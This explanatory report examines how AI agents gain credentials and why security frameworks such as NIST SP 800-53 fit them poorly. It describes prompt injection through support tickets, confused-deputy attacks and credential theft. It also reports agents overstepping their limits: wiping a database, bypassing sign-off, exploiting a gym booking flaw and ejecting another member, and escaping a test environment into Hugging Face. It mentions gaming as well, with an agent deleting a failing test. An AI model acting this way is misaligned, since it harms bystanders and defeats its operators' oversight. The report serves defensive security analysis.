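# AI agents with access to networks, code and sensitive data: why existing cybersecurity frameworks fall short

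## What is an AI agent, and how does it get access?

An AI agent is a computer system in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by using software tools, with little human intervention. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, reconcile invoices and investigate failing servers. To do this work, agents need access, so companies give them logins, keys and permission to read or change confidential data. Organisations rely on cybersecurity frameworks, which are published sets of security practices, to protect such access. These frameworks were written mainly for people and for programs that do only what their code specifies. Agents fit neither description well, and specialists disagree about how much of the existing practice still works for them.

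In US federal documents since the end of September 2026, "super intelligence" or "SI" usually means AI, because an executive order told agencies to swap the words. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the existing legal definition stays the same for now.

### The parts of an agent

A common short definition is that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Inference after coding agents* (2026) takes this definition from the software developer Simon Willison.

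A software firm of sixty people sells a booking system to hotels. Hotels report faults through a support desk, and the firm has set up a maintenance agent to fix the simpler ones. The agent reads a support ticket, finds the fault in the code repository (the shared store of the firm's source code and its history), edits the code, runs the tests, and deploys the corrected version to the cloud servers that run the product.

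An AI agent is built around a large language model, which takes text in and puts text out. The model can't open a file or contact a server by itself. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), it becomes an agent only when other software gives it at least a memory and some tools. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as reading a file or running a command. The surrounding software, called the harness, passes information to the model, runs the tools the model calls and enforces limits.

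Say a hotel complains that stays running past the end of February show the wrong checkout date. The harness puts together a text for the model, containing the firm's standing instructions, a description of each tool, and the ticket. The model replies with a request to search the code for "checkout". The harness checks that its rules allow the search, runs it, adds the result to the text and sends it all back. The model's next replies are requests to open one of the files, then to change a line, then to run the tests. Two tests fail. The harness returns the error messages, the model replies with a different change, the tests pass, and the model sends a request for deployment. Nobody at the firm wrote down these steps beforehand. The loop ends when the model's reply contains no further request, or when the harness reaches a limit on time or cost.

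The model never touches the repository or the cloud directly. It outputs a request for an action, and the harness carries out the action using credentials the firm has given it (passwords, keys or tokens that prove an identity or grant access). This matters for security because the firm can enforce rules outside the model. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) defines a harness as having a loop, an interface to tools, some management of what goes into the model's limited working text, and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. A harness that refuses every Friday deployment would meet that last requirement, but an instruction never to deploy on a Friday would not, since the model may ignore it. De Macedo regards politely instructing a model as the weakest of controls.

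The separation is weaker in practice than it sounds. Many coding agents have a tool that runs any command on the machine, and a command can read any file the account can read, including one where somebody has left a key.

The harness also handles memory. The model retains nothing from one run to the next, so the harness saves progress notes and summaries to files and later adds them back to the model's input. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) lists this as a standard part of a harness, along with the permission settings that determine which commands need a person's consent and which folders the agent can change. An update to any of these parts can alter what the agent does. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) notes that a new version of a coding agent's harness may change the available tools, the handling of context or the point at which the loop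 stops, while the model stays the same. If the hotel-software firm approves an agent in March, it approves a specific combination of model, harness and permissions, which a routine update in April may change.

### Chatbot, script, employee

*Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes most uses of language models as passive, because the model responds to a prompt but does not pursue goals of its own accord or act on outside systems. A plain chatbot works this way. If it gives an engineer a bad command, the engineer still has to run it, whereas the harness runs the maintenance agent's commands unless a rule stops it. The line between chatbot and agent is blurry, and the discussion paper *Securing Agentic AI* treats being an agent as a matter of degree along several dimensions. A support chatbot that can issue refunds is already a fair way towards being an agent.

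Comparing an agent with a script is more awkward for security teams, because they are used to scripts. A script that copies the booking database every night does the same thing each time. Someone can read its code, list the two systems it touches and limit its account to those two. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contrasts the code-based automation that companies have run for well over a decade with systems that make decisions and act with limited supervision. The model generates the maintenance agent's steps during the work, based on what it has just read, so two runs on the same ticket may take different routes. Booth and colleagues ask the public how an organisation can give an agent only the access it needs when nobody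 can fully predict its actions at the time of deployment.

In that respect an agent looks more like an employee, who also gets a loose instruction ("sort out the checkout bug") and works out the steps. *Securing Agentic AI* takes up the idea of agents as "digital teammates", with job descriptions, training, and a human owner on record for each one. That seems sensible, but an agent can make hundreds of requests in the time a person takes to read one ticket. It also has no job to lose, and it won't remember last month's warning unless the harness includes it in the notes supplied at the start of each run. Some agents can start other agents to handle parts of a task, as *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* notes, in guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. An agent may also follow an instruction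 that a stranger has hidden in a ticket, a weakness called prompt injection.

### The vocabulary of access

Security staff divide access control into two parts. Authentication checks who is asking. When the maintenance agent connects to the repository, the repository verifies the agent's credential. Authorisation determines what that identity may do. For instance, the agent might be allowed to read and change the code but not delete the repository. Under the rule of least privilege, an account gets only the access its task needs. An audit log records which account did what, and when.

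A control is a specific safeguard, such as a quarterly review of who still holds an account. A framework is a published set of such practices or requirements. It may be voluntary, like the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, or binding. Most access controls rely on each account representing a known person or program. Whether that holds for an agent depends on how the agent got access.

### Four ways in

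The quickest way to give an agent access is to install it on a laptop and let it run under the user's own login. Developers like this because the agent can immediately use everything they can. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by the identity specialists Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, explains that the agent in effect impersonates the user, with all of the user's access, so the organisation may be unable to show whether the person or the agent ran a given command. The organisation also has trouble keeping a central list of agents scattered across staff laptops. Fisher and Galluzzo expect local agents to persist anyway, and recommend a hardened harness or a sandbox, a closed-off environment where the agent can run code but reach only a limited part of the machine. Giving an agent one's password for an online service raises the same accountability problem.

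An AI agent can get access through a service account, which is an account used by a program rather than a person. Unlike a borrowed login, a service account can let the audit log show the agent under its own name. The problem is usually the credential. Many teams create an API key (a string of characters that lets one program call another), paste it into the agent's settings and leave it there for months or years. The key does not prove who is using it, since anyone with a copy can use it, and Fisher and Galluzzo report that keys often sit unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. They add that API keys tend to give broad access to a service, with no finer limits on what the holder may do there. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn about several agents sharing one key, which means the log no longer shows each agent under its own name.

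**Delegated access through OAuth.** OAuth is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. Suppose the firm's support manager wants the agent to read tickets. The harness sends the manager to the support desk's own login page, where the manager signs in and sees a list of the permissions the agent wants, perhaps "read tickets" and "post replies". If the manager approves, the support desk issues a token, and the harness presents that token with each request. The harness never sees the password, the token can have an expiry date, and the manager can withdraw it without changing anything else. Full delegation means granting an agent limited authority to act for a person, with both identities on record. Whether a token achieves that depends on how the service has set it up. The available permissions may also be broader than the agent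 needs. If the support desk offers only "read all tickets", the agent can read every ticket. Fisher and Galluzzo caution that moving to modern protocols does not by itself fix overly broad access.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a small program that gives agents access to a service, such as a code repository, by offering a list of tools with a description of each. The harness fetches the list and passes it to the model, the model selects a tool, and the server carries out the call. Without such a standard, developers would have to write a separate connection for every pairing of agent and service.

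MCP is a route for credentials, not a new kind of credential, so a product's "MCP support" does not settle the access question. Booth and colleagues note that the protocol relies on existing identity standards and uses OAuth as its primary method of authorising agents. The server still needs its own access to the service behind it, and if a developer has given it a long-lived key with full rights, every agent that connects may inherit those rights. Tools can also send text back to the model, and an MCP feature called elicitation allows the user to be asked for more information during a task. Elicitation can help clarify an ambiguous ticket, but it could also be used to ask for a password, despite a warning against this in the protocol's own text.

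### What the maintenance agent holds

Real deployments tend to mix these routes, and so does the invented firm. Its agent began as an experiment on one engineer's laptop, reading tickets and suggesting fixes. It did well, so the firm let it edit and later deploy code, and it now has six credentials.

| Credential | Route | What it opens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The engineer's own login | Laptop version, still in use for urgent fixes | Everything the engineer can reach, including email, internal chat and the live customer database |
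| Support-desk token | OAuth, approved by the support manager | All tickets from all hotels, with attachments, and the power to reply in the firm's name |
| Repository token | OAuth, through an MCP server | Reading and changing the source code of every product, plus any passwords left in old files |
| Test-system account | Service account | Running code on the test machines, which hold a copy of some real bookings |
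| Cloud deployment key | Long-lived key for a service account, two years old | Replacing the software on the live servers and reading their settings, among them the database password |
| Model-provider key | Long-lived key | The firm's paid account with the company that runs the model |

Few rows match their task exactly. To fix a checkout date, the agent needs one ticket, one product's code and the right to deploy that product. But the agent can also use the deployment key to read settings that include the database password, so it can reach more than the firm meant to grant.

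The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations never to grant an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The maintenance agent's access and use clearly go against that advice, but it gained its access in a fairly ordinary way. A survey of government agencies and enterprises in *Securing Agentic AI* found that many agents begin with read-only access and gain narrow rights to make changes once they have proved reliable. The hotel-software firm did roughly the same, but the rights it granted were not narrow and it never revoked the early ones. Any hotel with a support login can now write text that reaches an agent able to change the live booking system.

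## What can go wrong when an agent reaches networks, cloud systems, code and data?

A hostile support ticket is only one of the risks to the hotel-software firm. Its maintenance agent could break the live booking system even when nobody is attacking, and a thief who had copied its deployment key could attack the firm without using the agent. Restoring a backup would repair the booking system but wouldn't stop the thief, so it helps to sort the risks by cause.

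### Five causes of harm

The simplest cause is a mistake the agent makes with permissions it holds. The maintenance agent might take the live database for the test copy and empty it, much as a coding agent wiped the database of the car-rental software firm PocketOS, as ITPro reported in *Nine seconds was all it took*. In a smaller case, a user asked a coding agent to close a single cryptocurrency position, and the agent moved nearly the whole balance, about 1,446 dollar-pegged tokens, into another of the user's accounts, according to a complaint cited in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026). Access controls rarely catch such errors because the credential is valid and permits the request.

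An outsider can also manipulate the agent, without needing access to the systems behind it, because the agent already has that access. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who reached the control panel of a trading agent and used deceptive prompts to make it send away 55.5 ether, worth about $106,200. Insiders can manipulate agents too. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give a hypothetical example in which an insider asks a patching agent to install a security update on every device and also clean up the firewall logs. The insider has no special rights, but the agent can write to the whole file system, so it installs the update and deletes the logs.

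An agent can understand its goal and face no attacker, yet still use means that nobody authorised. In an Australian case that became public in August 2026, a man named Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, asked the agent program OpenClaw, with Anthropic's Claude, to book a popular morning class at his gym. NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System* reports that the agent found a flaw in the booking software and used it to book months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for a class that week, and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that it had removed another member from the list while testing what it could do, which Andrew had not asked for. When he told it to undo the change, it said it could not put the person back.

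The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded within a day and classed the case as specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves an objective through a shortcut that conflicts with the user's intent. The public story rests largely on Andrew's account, and the booking company would not discuss it. The booking software is arguably also to blame, because it had no safeguard to stop one customer cancelling another's place, as Axios noted in *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). A skilled and determined gym member could presumably have done the same, but few people would look for security flaws to get into a fitness class. Andrew's agent did so within minutes, unasked, and the person who lost their place had never used it. OpenAI's agents did something similar on a far larger scale when they left a test environment and broke into the AI platform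 Hugging Face.

An attacker can steal an agent's credentials directly, which is easier when keys are long-lived or shared. The attacker then acts under the agent's identity, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that monitoring software trained on normal behaviour may not flag the activity. Instructions given to the model don't prevent this, because the attacker never interacts with the model.

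Finally, a failure can spread from one agent to others, because agents often accept an invented fact or a planted instruction from each other without checking it. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that one compromised sub-agent can carry an attack through a network of agents that trust each other. Agents that interact may also belong to different companies. Solomon (2026), in *When AI agents interact*, introduces research from the Australian AI Safety Institute on what happens when a firm's agents deal with those of its partners, suppliers and customers. If a hotel chain set up its own agent to file fault reports, the maintenance agent would be reading text from another agent that might itself have been misled.

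### The agencies' five risk categories

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies, together covering all five countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, published guidance that divides the subject differently. Its five categories mostly describe where a weakness lies, and each has a counterpart at the hotel-software firm.

| Category | Weakness | At the hotel-software firm |
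| --- | --- | --- |
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs, or someone can pass as the agent | The deployment key also opens the database password |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure: for instance, the system checks permissions only at start-up | The test machines hold real bookings |
| Behaviour | The agent acts in ways its owner did not intend, through error, shortcuts or manipulation | The agent deletes a failing test to make the tests pass |
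| Structure | Trouble travels between connected agents, tools and outside components | A faulty update to an MCP server feeds the agent bad instructions |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell what caused an action | Under the borrowed login, the log shows the engineer's name for the agent's work |

Mistakes, manipulation and the use of unauthorised means fall under behaviour, credential theft under privilege, and spreading failures under structure. The other two categories are more about what makes an incident worse than what starts it. Poor configuration lets an incident grow, and poor records delay people's understanding of it. Excess privilege encourages credential theft and also determines how much damage an incident can do, whatever its cause.

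The agencies' main example, an invented procurement agent, shows how the categories can combine. An organisation wants an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers without supervision. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to the finance system, email and the contract archive, and reviews those permissions only once, when the agent starts work. Over the following months, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and stop questioning it. An attacker then compromises a minor outside tool that the agent uses and nobody regards as sensitive, and through it gains all the agent's permissions. The attacker uses carefully worded requests to make the agent change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do. No alert goes off, and the attack takes longer to discover because the audit log shows a trusted agent approving payments, which is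 its job.

Security specialists call this a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that someone tricks into using its authority for a person who lacks it. The agencies list the scenario under privilege, but it also involves a configuration fault (the single permission review), a structural fault (the other agents' trust) and an accountability failure (the misleading log). Better judgement in the model might have stopped some of the requests, but narrower access would have limited the loss even if the model had carried out every one.

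### What each kind of access adds

Mostafavi (2026) points out in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that a successful attack on a chatbot produces bad text, whereas one on an agent with a command line and cloud access can give the attacker control of the whole machine. The damage depends on what the agent can reach.

**Internal networks** often let an intruder with a foothold in one system reach others, because many company systems do not face the internet and rely partly on that for protection. Security staff call this lateral movement. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation connects an outside scheduling component to an agent that sorts support tickets, without examining what access the component needs. An attacker compromises the component. Because the agent keeps relying on permission decisions that it stored earlier, the attacker can use account-management functions that should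 have required a fresh check each time. Nothing separates this agent from the ones that handle billing and refunds, so the attacker moves on to those. Similarly, if the hotel-software firm's test machines share a network with payroll, the agent's right to run code on them is also a possible route to payroll.

Cloud infrastructure mainly adds speed and scale. A program can create or destroy a whole system with one request, and the provider charges for whatever it uses. Wang and colleagues recount how Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, inherited an engineer's elevated access for a bug fix, bypassed the two-person sign-off required for production changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. An agent can also run up large bills without breaking anything. Halamish and Tokarev mention a loop that made 2.3 million paid calls to an outside service over one weekend,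 and a coding agent that spent $4,200 in three hours by retrying a task. Every call in such a loop may be permissible, so checking each request would not stop it, but a limit on total spending would.

A change to a code repository reaches everyone who uses the software. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent of the app-building service Lovable wrote an access check the wrong way round, so that it let in the people it should have blocked. Nobody noticed, and the fault went out in more than 170 apps. The maintenance agent can change the source code of every product the firm sells, so one bad edit could reach all its hotels at the next release. Attackers can use the same route. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists a case in which somebody used an exposed release token to publish an unauthorised version of a software package. Agents also take in code from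 public sources. Krebs on Security (2026) describes an experiment that showed how easily an attacker could exploit ClawHub, a public store of downloadable add-ons for OpenClaw.

Unlike the other harms, a leak of sensitive data can't be reversed. A firm can restore a deleted database if it has a backup, but it can't undo the disclosure of a customer list. Leaks may also be hard to spot. Wang and colleagues note that Microsoft Copilot kept returning stored content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private. An agent also creates new sensitive material as it works. A summary of fifty tickets, for example, may well be more useful to a thief than any one of them. Halamish and Tokarev argue that an agent's prompts, plans and intermediate results need the same protection as the records they draw on.

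### How two harmless permissions combine

The support manager gave the maintenance agent two permissions on the support desk, "read tickets" and "post replies". Reading tickets is harmless if the agent cannot send anything out, and posting replies is harmless if the agent has information only about the ticket it is answering.

Suppose a hotel in Leeds writes in to ask whether anyone else has had the February checkout fault. The agent searches the old tickets and finds a match from a hotel in Porto, with a screenshot that shows where the date goes wrong. It attaches the screenshot to its reply, but the image also shows forty guests' names and passport numbers. The support desk allows both the search and the reply because the agent's token covers reading and replying, and neither log entry looks odd.

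Nobody meant any harm in Leeds, but a dishonest customer could ask the same question on purpose, or hide a request for other hotels' attachments in a long fault report. The agent has private data, can communicate with the outside, and reads content from people the firm has no reason to trust. This combination is known as the "lethal trifecta", which an expert described to reporters in The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026). Chu makes the more general point that authorised actions can cause harm in combination even when no single one is harmful. The usual permission review can miss this because the manager judges each permission separately, and here would approve both.

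### How often does it happen?

Nobody knows how often agents cause harm. To calculate a rate, someone would need the number of agents in use and the number of harmful events, and no one has a reliable figure for either. The available evidence comes from incident collections, which depend on what people choose to publish, and from surveys, mostly paid for by companies that sell security products.

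Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University searched June 2026 snapshots of two public AI incident databases. They kept 695 cases in which a deployed agent failed in its dealings with people, and in 261 of these the agent went beyond what the user had asked. Their definition is broad enough to include an image tool that lightened a student's skin when she wanted a more professional photograph. In 91 of the 261 cases the agent was acting with high autonomy. These are closer to the subject here, but they still include consumer cases, such as an agent that bought eggs when its user had only asked where to find cheap ones. The coding looks careful, and two people independently labelled a fifth of the cases and mostly agreed. But when the team checked a sample of the records their search had passed over, about 8% belonged in the study, which suggests they missed around 230 cases. They decline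 to draw any conclusion about how common such failures are.

Kumar and colleagues' collection is more focused on security, with 487 records up to early September 2026. Well over half describe weaknesses that researchers found or demonstrated, nearly all without real victims. Another 92 records involve no attacker, and 87 of those involve real harm. But many of the 92 concern physical machines, or people who acted on bad AI output. Only 38 concern generative AI systems that acted by themselves, of which 34 did real harm. That high proportion is unsurprising, since companies seldom announce near misses. Among all the records of generative systems that acted, attacked or not, 81 of 336 (24%) involved real harm. Leaving out the ten most prolific publishers raises that to 40%. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the percentage depends heavily on who was publishing, and disclose that their employer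 sells agent-security products.

The count of 188 cases without an outside attacker comes from Halamish and Tokarev, who work for the data-security company Cyera. They gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, had an AI model sort them, and reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases, including the 188. Their three categories of harm add up to 218, which matches neither total, and they do not explain the difference. The sources range from news reports to complaints by single users, and the cases include stalled robotaxis as well as company agents. Three runaway loops are reported separately but each cost $47,000, so the same story may have been counted more than once. The collection is useful for its examples, but 188 should not be treated as a measurement.

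The trends disagree too. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December. *The CASE Framework* (2026), which covers a much smaller set of 62 incidents, has 37 from 2025 and 11 from the first seven months of 2026, about half the monthly pace. Late reporting may explain part of that drop, but both trends probably reflect mostly the collectors' sources and methods. Automated monitoring can also mix actual harm with warnings. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that attaches AI-generated labels to news stories. It has an entry for the gym case, *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), but also one for a security vendor's warning about future risks, *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* (2026), which involved no actual harm.

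Surveys produce much higher numbers. The security company Trellix surveyed 600 security chiefs at firms with more than 1,000 employees, and 95% of companies had linked an AI agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident in the past year. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) notes that this counts any linked incident, however trivial. On average, AI accounted for 28% of insider incidents, compared with 43% for careless people and 29% for deliberate abuse. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals for *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), and 65% reported at least one agent-related incident in the past year. The gap between 65% and 95% is probably due to the surveys asking different people different questions. Neither figure shows much about how severe the incidents were.

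The Alliance also asked whether firms know which agents they have. Some 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see their agents, yet 82% had discovered an unknown one within the past year, so at least half of respondents were in both groups. Both answers can be true, since a firm that searches well will find unknown agents and may be more confident afterwards. The Alliance's press release said that 82% "have unknown AI agents" running now, but the finding covers only discoveries within the past year. Perhaps more worrying, only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, and an abandoned agent may keep its credentials, as Infosecurity Magazine pointed out in *AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms*.

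Two more Cloud Security Alliance surveys suggest that any inventory of agents is likely to be rough. In one from March 2026, 68% of organisations could not clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. In another, a survey of 285 professionals commissioned by the identity company Strata, 58% estimated that they had between 1 and 100 agents. The Alliance noted that the answers showed confusion about what counts as an agent. Token Security, which commissioned the 65% survey, sells software for finding and managing such accounts, so it has an interest in alarming results. But the survey may also undercount incidents, because people can report them only for the agents they know about, and a firm with a poor inventory may honestly report a year without any.

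## What do existing security frameworks assume about who is acting?

An up-to-date list of accounts and their owners is one of the oldest requirements in security, and every major framework includes some version of it. The hotel-software firm would probably have to meet this requirement and many others before a large hotel chain or a government would buy its booking system.

### The main frameworks

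The NIST Cybersecurity Framework, now in version 2.0 (2024), is the most general, and any organisation can adopt it voluntarily. It consists of outcomes under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. One outcome is that the organisation manages the identities and credentials of its authorised users, services and hardware. The organisation decides how to do this. Companies mostly use the framework to compare the outcomes they achieve now with those they are aiming for.

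NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) goes into much more detail. US federal agencies must apply it, and private companies borrow from it. It is a catalogue of controls, each with a code such as AC-2, where AC stands for access control. Many controls have numbered enhancements that make them stricter. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for certifying cloud services, lists 1,014 active controls and enhancements in its *Full Rev5 Control Reference*. It also sets baselines, the minimum sets of controls that a provider must meet, and Class D is the most demanding. Many controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. AC-2, for example, requires a regular review of accounts but leaves the interval open, so one company can apply it much more strictly than another.

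NIST last revised the SP 800-53 catalogue in August 2025, focusing on software updates and patches. It also plans versions of the controls for AI agents, but *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed these as future work in October 2026.

*Zero Trust Architecture* (NIST SP 800-207, 2020) sets out zero trust, a way of designing networks to limit lateral movement. A request is not trusted just because it comes from inside the network. A policy engine decides whether to grant access based on factors such as the identity behind the request and the condition of the device, and an enforcement point then opens or blocks the connection. The design covers programs as well as people. A short passage also covers AI and other software agents that help run a network's security, and warns that an attacker who can interact with such an agent might trick it into acting on the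 attacker's behalf.

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard focused more on management than technology. A company must assess its own risks, choose controls to address them, compare those controls with the 93 listed in the standard's annex, and keep checking and correcting the result. An independent body audits the company and issues a certificate.

A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion on a service company's controls, judged against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report covers the design of the controls at a particular date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Customers ask for these reports before they hand over data, and FedRAMP accepts a Type II report as one route to its Class A certification.

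ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 both give a company a lot of say over its own controls, so an audit can be less informative than it looks. If the hotel-software firm's stated control is that a manager reviews every account each quarter, and the manager completes and signs all four reviews, the auditor will correctly find that the control worked all year. But the manager could see only that the maintenance agent's deployment key was still in use, which gives little idea of what the agent might do with it next week.

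### Programs as well as people

Existing security frameworks cover software and devices as well as human users, although they are often said to cover only humans. NIST's notes on AC-2 include service accounts among the account types that an organisation has to manage, and NIST defines the subjects of access control as "users or processes acting on behalf of users". The Cybersecurity Framework's outcome on credentials covers services and hardware. IA-9, an identification and authentication control, deals specifically with one service proving its identity to another.

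Several faults at the hotel-software firm therefore go against existing rules. FedRAMP's *Identification and Authentication (IA)* requires credentials to be changed at set intervals or after set events, and a two-year-old deployment key probably fails that requirement. At Classes C and D it also bans unencrypted fixed credentials inside applications, so a provider at that level could not paste an API key into an agent's settings. These rules apply whether the program holding the key is an AI agent or a nightly backup.

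The frameworks contain little that is specific to AI. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) compares five of them with a list of ten causes of failure. It notes that the Cybersecurity Framework has no AI-specific controls, and that no control in ISO/IEC 27001 covers AI tools brought in by staff outside the IT department. The paper is mostly about civil servants who paste official data into chatbots, so it applies only partly to agents. The lack of AI-specific controls is also weak evidence of a gap, because general rules about accounts or suppliers apply to AI products without naming them. The paper's more practical point is that consumer AI tools don't appear on standard asset registers. The copy of the maintenance agent on the engineer's laptop could easily be missing too, and a firm can't apply controls to an agent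 it doesn't know about.

The harder problem remains when the firm knows about the agent and follows the rules. SP 800-53 covers people, who make choices, work fairly slowly and can answer for the results, and processes, which are fast but do only what their code specifies. The organisation can therefore treat a process's actions as those of the person it works for. The maintenance agent has a process's credentials and speed, but nobody has fixed its choices in advance. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* holds that organisations can use SP 800-53 to manage risks to AI systems by methods similar to those for any software. How far that is true depends on the control.

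### Accounts and privileges

Under AC-2 (account management), an organisation decides which types of account to allow, appoints managers for them, approves new accounts, monitors their use and removes those it no longer needs. It must tell account managers within a set time when a user leaves or transfers, or when someone's need to know changes. The personnel office can supply this information for employees. The maintenance agent doesn't resign or change departments, but its job changes when somebody rewrites its standing instructions or connects another tool, and the account manager may not be told.

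AC-2 also ties access to "intended system usage". A backup script's intended use is more or less what its code does, and an employee's is set out in a job description. The maintenance agent's intended use is to fix faults that hotels report, which could justify opening almost any file in the repository.

Some of the enhancements fit agents badly because they rely on human habits. One is to watch for unusual account use, such as NIST's examples of logins at odd hours or from odd locations, but an agent may work at three every morning from the same server. Another is to disable the accounts of high-risk individuals, including those through whom adversaries will cause harm. The maintenance agent arguably always belongs in that group, since any hotel can write text that it reads. Other enhancements suit agents rather well. An organisation can restrict an account to certain days or a set duration,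 much as a harness does when it refuses Friday deployments. It can also cap the number of sessions an account runs at once, which would limit how many copies of an agent work in parallel.

AC-6, the least privilege control, allows users and the processes acting for them only the access "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks". This requires knowing what a task needs before it starts, which nobody fully knows for either an employee or an agent. Companies usually give employees somewhat more access than they need and rely on their judgement not to misuse it. If the firm gives the maintenance agent too little access, the agent gets stuck on the first ticket that needs an unusual file, but if the firm gives it enough for every ticket, most of that access is unnecessary for any one of them.

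AC-6 is still useful. The firm could limit the agent to one product's code and keep the database password out of the settings that the deployment key opens. NIST also advises organisations to consider creating extra processes, roles and accounts to achieve least privilege. For the maintenance agent, that might mean one account for reading tickets and another for deployment.

One enhancement, AC-6(8), comes close to addressing the confused deputy problem. It prevents chosen software from running with higher privileges than the person who runs it, because otherwise that person may indirectly gain powers nobody assigned to them. Similarly, a hotel clerk who writes a ticket gains some indirect influence over an agent with a deployment key. But the clerk isn't running the agent in the usual sense and has no account on the firm's servers, so an assessor could reasonably conclude that the enhancement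 doesn't apply. FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)* requires it only at Class D.

### Identity and responsibility

IA-2 requires an organisation to identify and authenticate each of its users, and to link that identity to any process acting for the user. The laptop version of the maintenance agent fits this wording, because the agent runs under the engineer's login and the system links its activity to the engineer. FedRAMP also requires multi-factor authentication that resists phishing, so the engineer may have to touch a security key in the morning. That confirms that the engineer was present at the start of the session, but not that the engineer would have wanted the two hundred commands the agent ran before lunch. This matters less with a conventional program, because the user chooses what it does by starting it.

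For connections between programs, IA-9 requires the organisation to identify and authenticate the services it has specified before they communicate. NIST's suggested methods include code signing and records of where software came from. These methods confirm that a service is genuine. With ordinary software, this also gives some assurance about its behaviour, since the genuine version is the one the organisation tested. But the signature on the maintenance agent's harness would still be valid even if a strange ticket led the agent to do something it had never done before. An outside provider may also host the model, in which case a signature on the firm's own software doesn't cover it. IA-9 is still worth applying because it stops an impostor from posing as the agent.

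AU-10, non-repudiation, makes the strongest link between identity and action. It calls for "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, or a process acting for one, performed certain actions. NIST's examples include sending an email, signing a contract and approving a procurement request. The evidence, usually a digital signature, is meant to prevent people from falsely denying what they did.

If the agent approves a purchase under the engineer's login, the signature is valid, but the engineer can truthfully deny having made the decision. The signature proves which credential was used, and AU-10 depends on that being nearly the same as proving who decided. Shared and stolen passwords already weaken that link, but they involve breaking the rules, whereas the agent had permission to use the login. The firm could hold the engineer responsible for everything the agent does under that login. This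 may be sensible and would encourage care, but the record still wouldn't show who made a given decision. Giving the agent its own identity helps more, because the log can then show that the agent acted and on whose behalf.

### What goes in and what comes out

The catalogue already has a control for leaks like the Porto screenshot, which resulted from combining two permissions that were harmless separately. AC-4, information flow enforcement, limits where information may travel, not who may see it. An organisation could use it to forbid any flow from one hotel's records to another hotel, even if the same account has permission to read the first hotel's records and write to the second hotel.

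To enforce such a rule, software has to recognise the information as it moves. It can use labels (a document marked Top Secret can't go to a destination cleared only for Secret) or filters that check file types, sizes and particular words. NIST acknowledges that such rules are hard to apply to images and ordinary prose, and suggests human review where software can't decide. This is a particular problem with agents because they mostly produce prose. The maintenance agent might read a labelled ticket and write an unlabelled sentence about a guest in Porto that shares hardly a word with the original. An employee could do that too, but the firm can expect an employee to know not to, and an employee answers far fewer tickets.

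One possible remedy in the catalogue is AC-16(1), which has a system label information as it is created and combined. The harness could give everything the agent writes the strictest label on anything the agent has read during the task. This would have stopped the Porto screenshot. It would also stop many harmless replies, because an agent that had searched the old tickets once could no longer write to any single hotel until it started afresh. To avoid this, the firm would have to restrict the search to tickets from the hotel that is asking, which is probably the better design anyway.

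SI-10 requires an organisation to check that inputs are valid. NIST's example is a field that accepts only numbers from 1 to 100 and so rejects "387" or "abc". An enhancement to the control covers injection attacks, in which data gets treated as a command. The usual defence is to pass data through a separate channel from commands, so that the database treats anything typed in a guest name field only as a name.

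All of this works only if somebody can define a valid input. That is easy for a checkout date, but a support ticket can contain any text, so a hostile ticket and an honest one will both pass a format check. The agent also has no separate channel for data, because the harness puts the ticket and the firm's instructions into the same text. SI-10 has another enhancement that restricts inputs to trusted sources, but an agent that could read only what the firm's staff wrote could not answer hotels' tickets.

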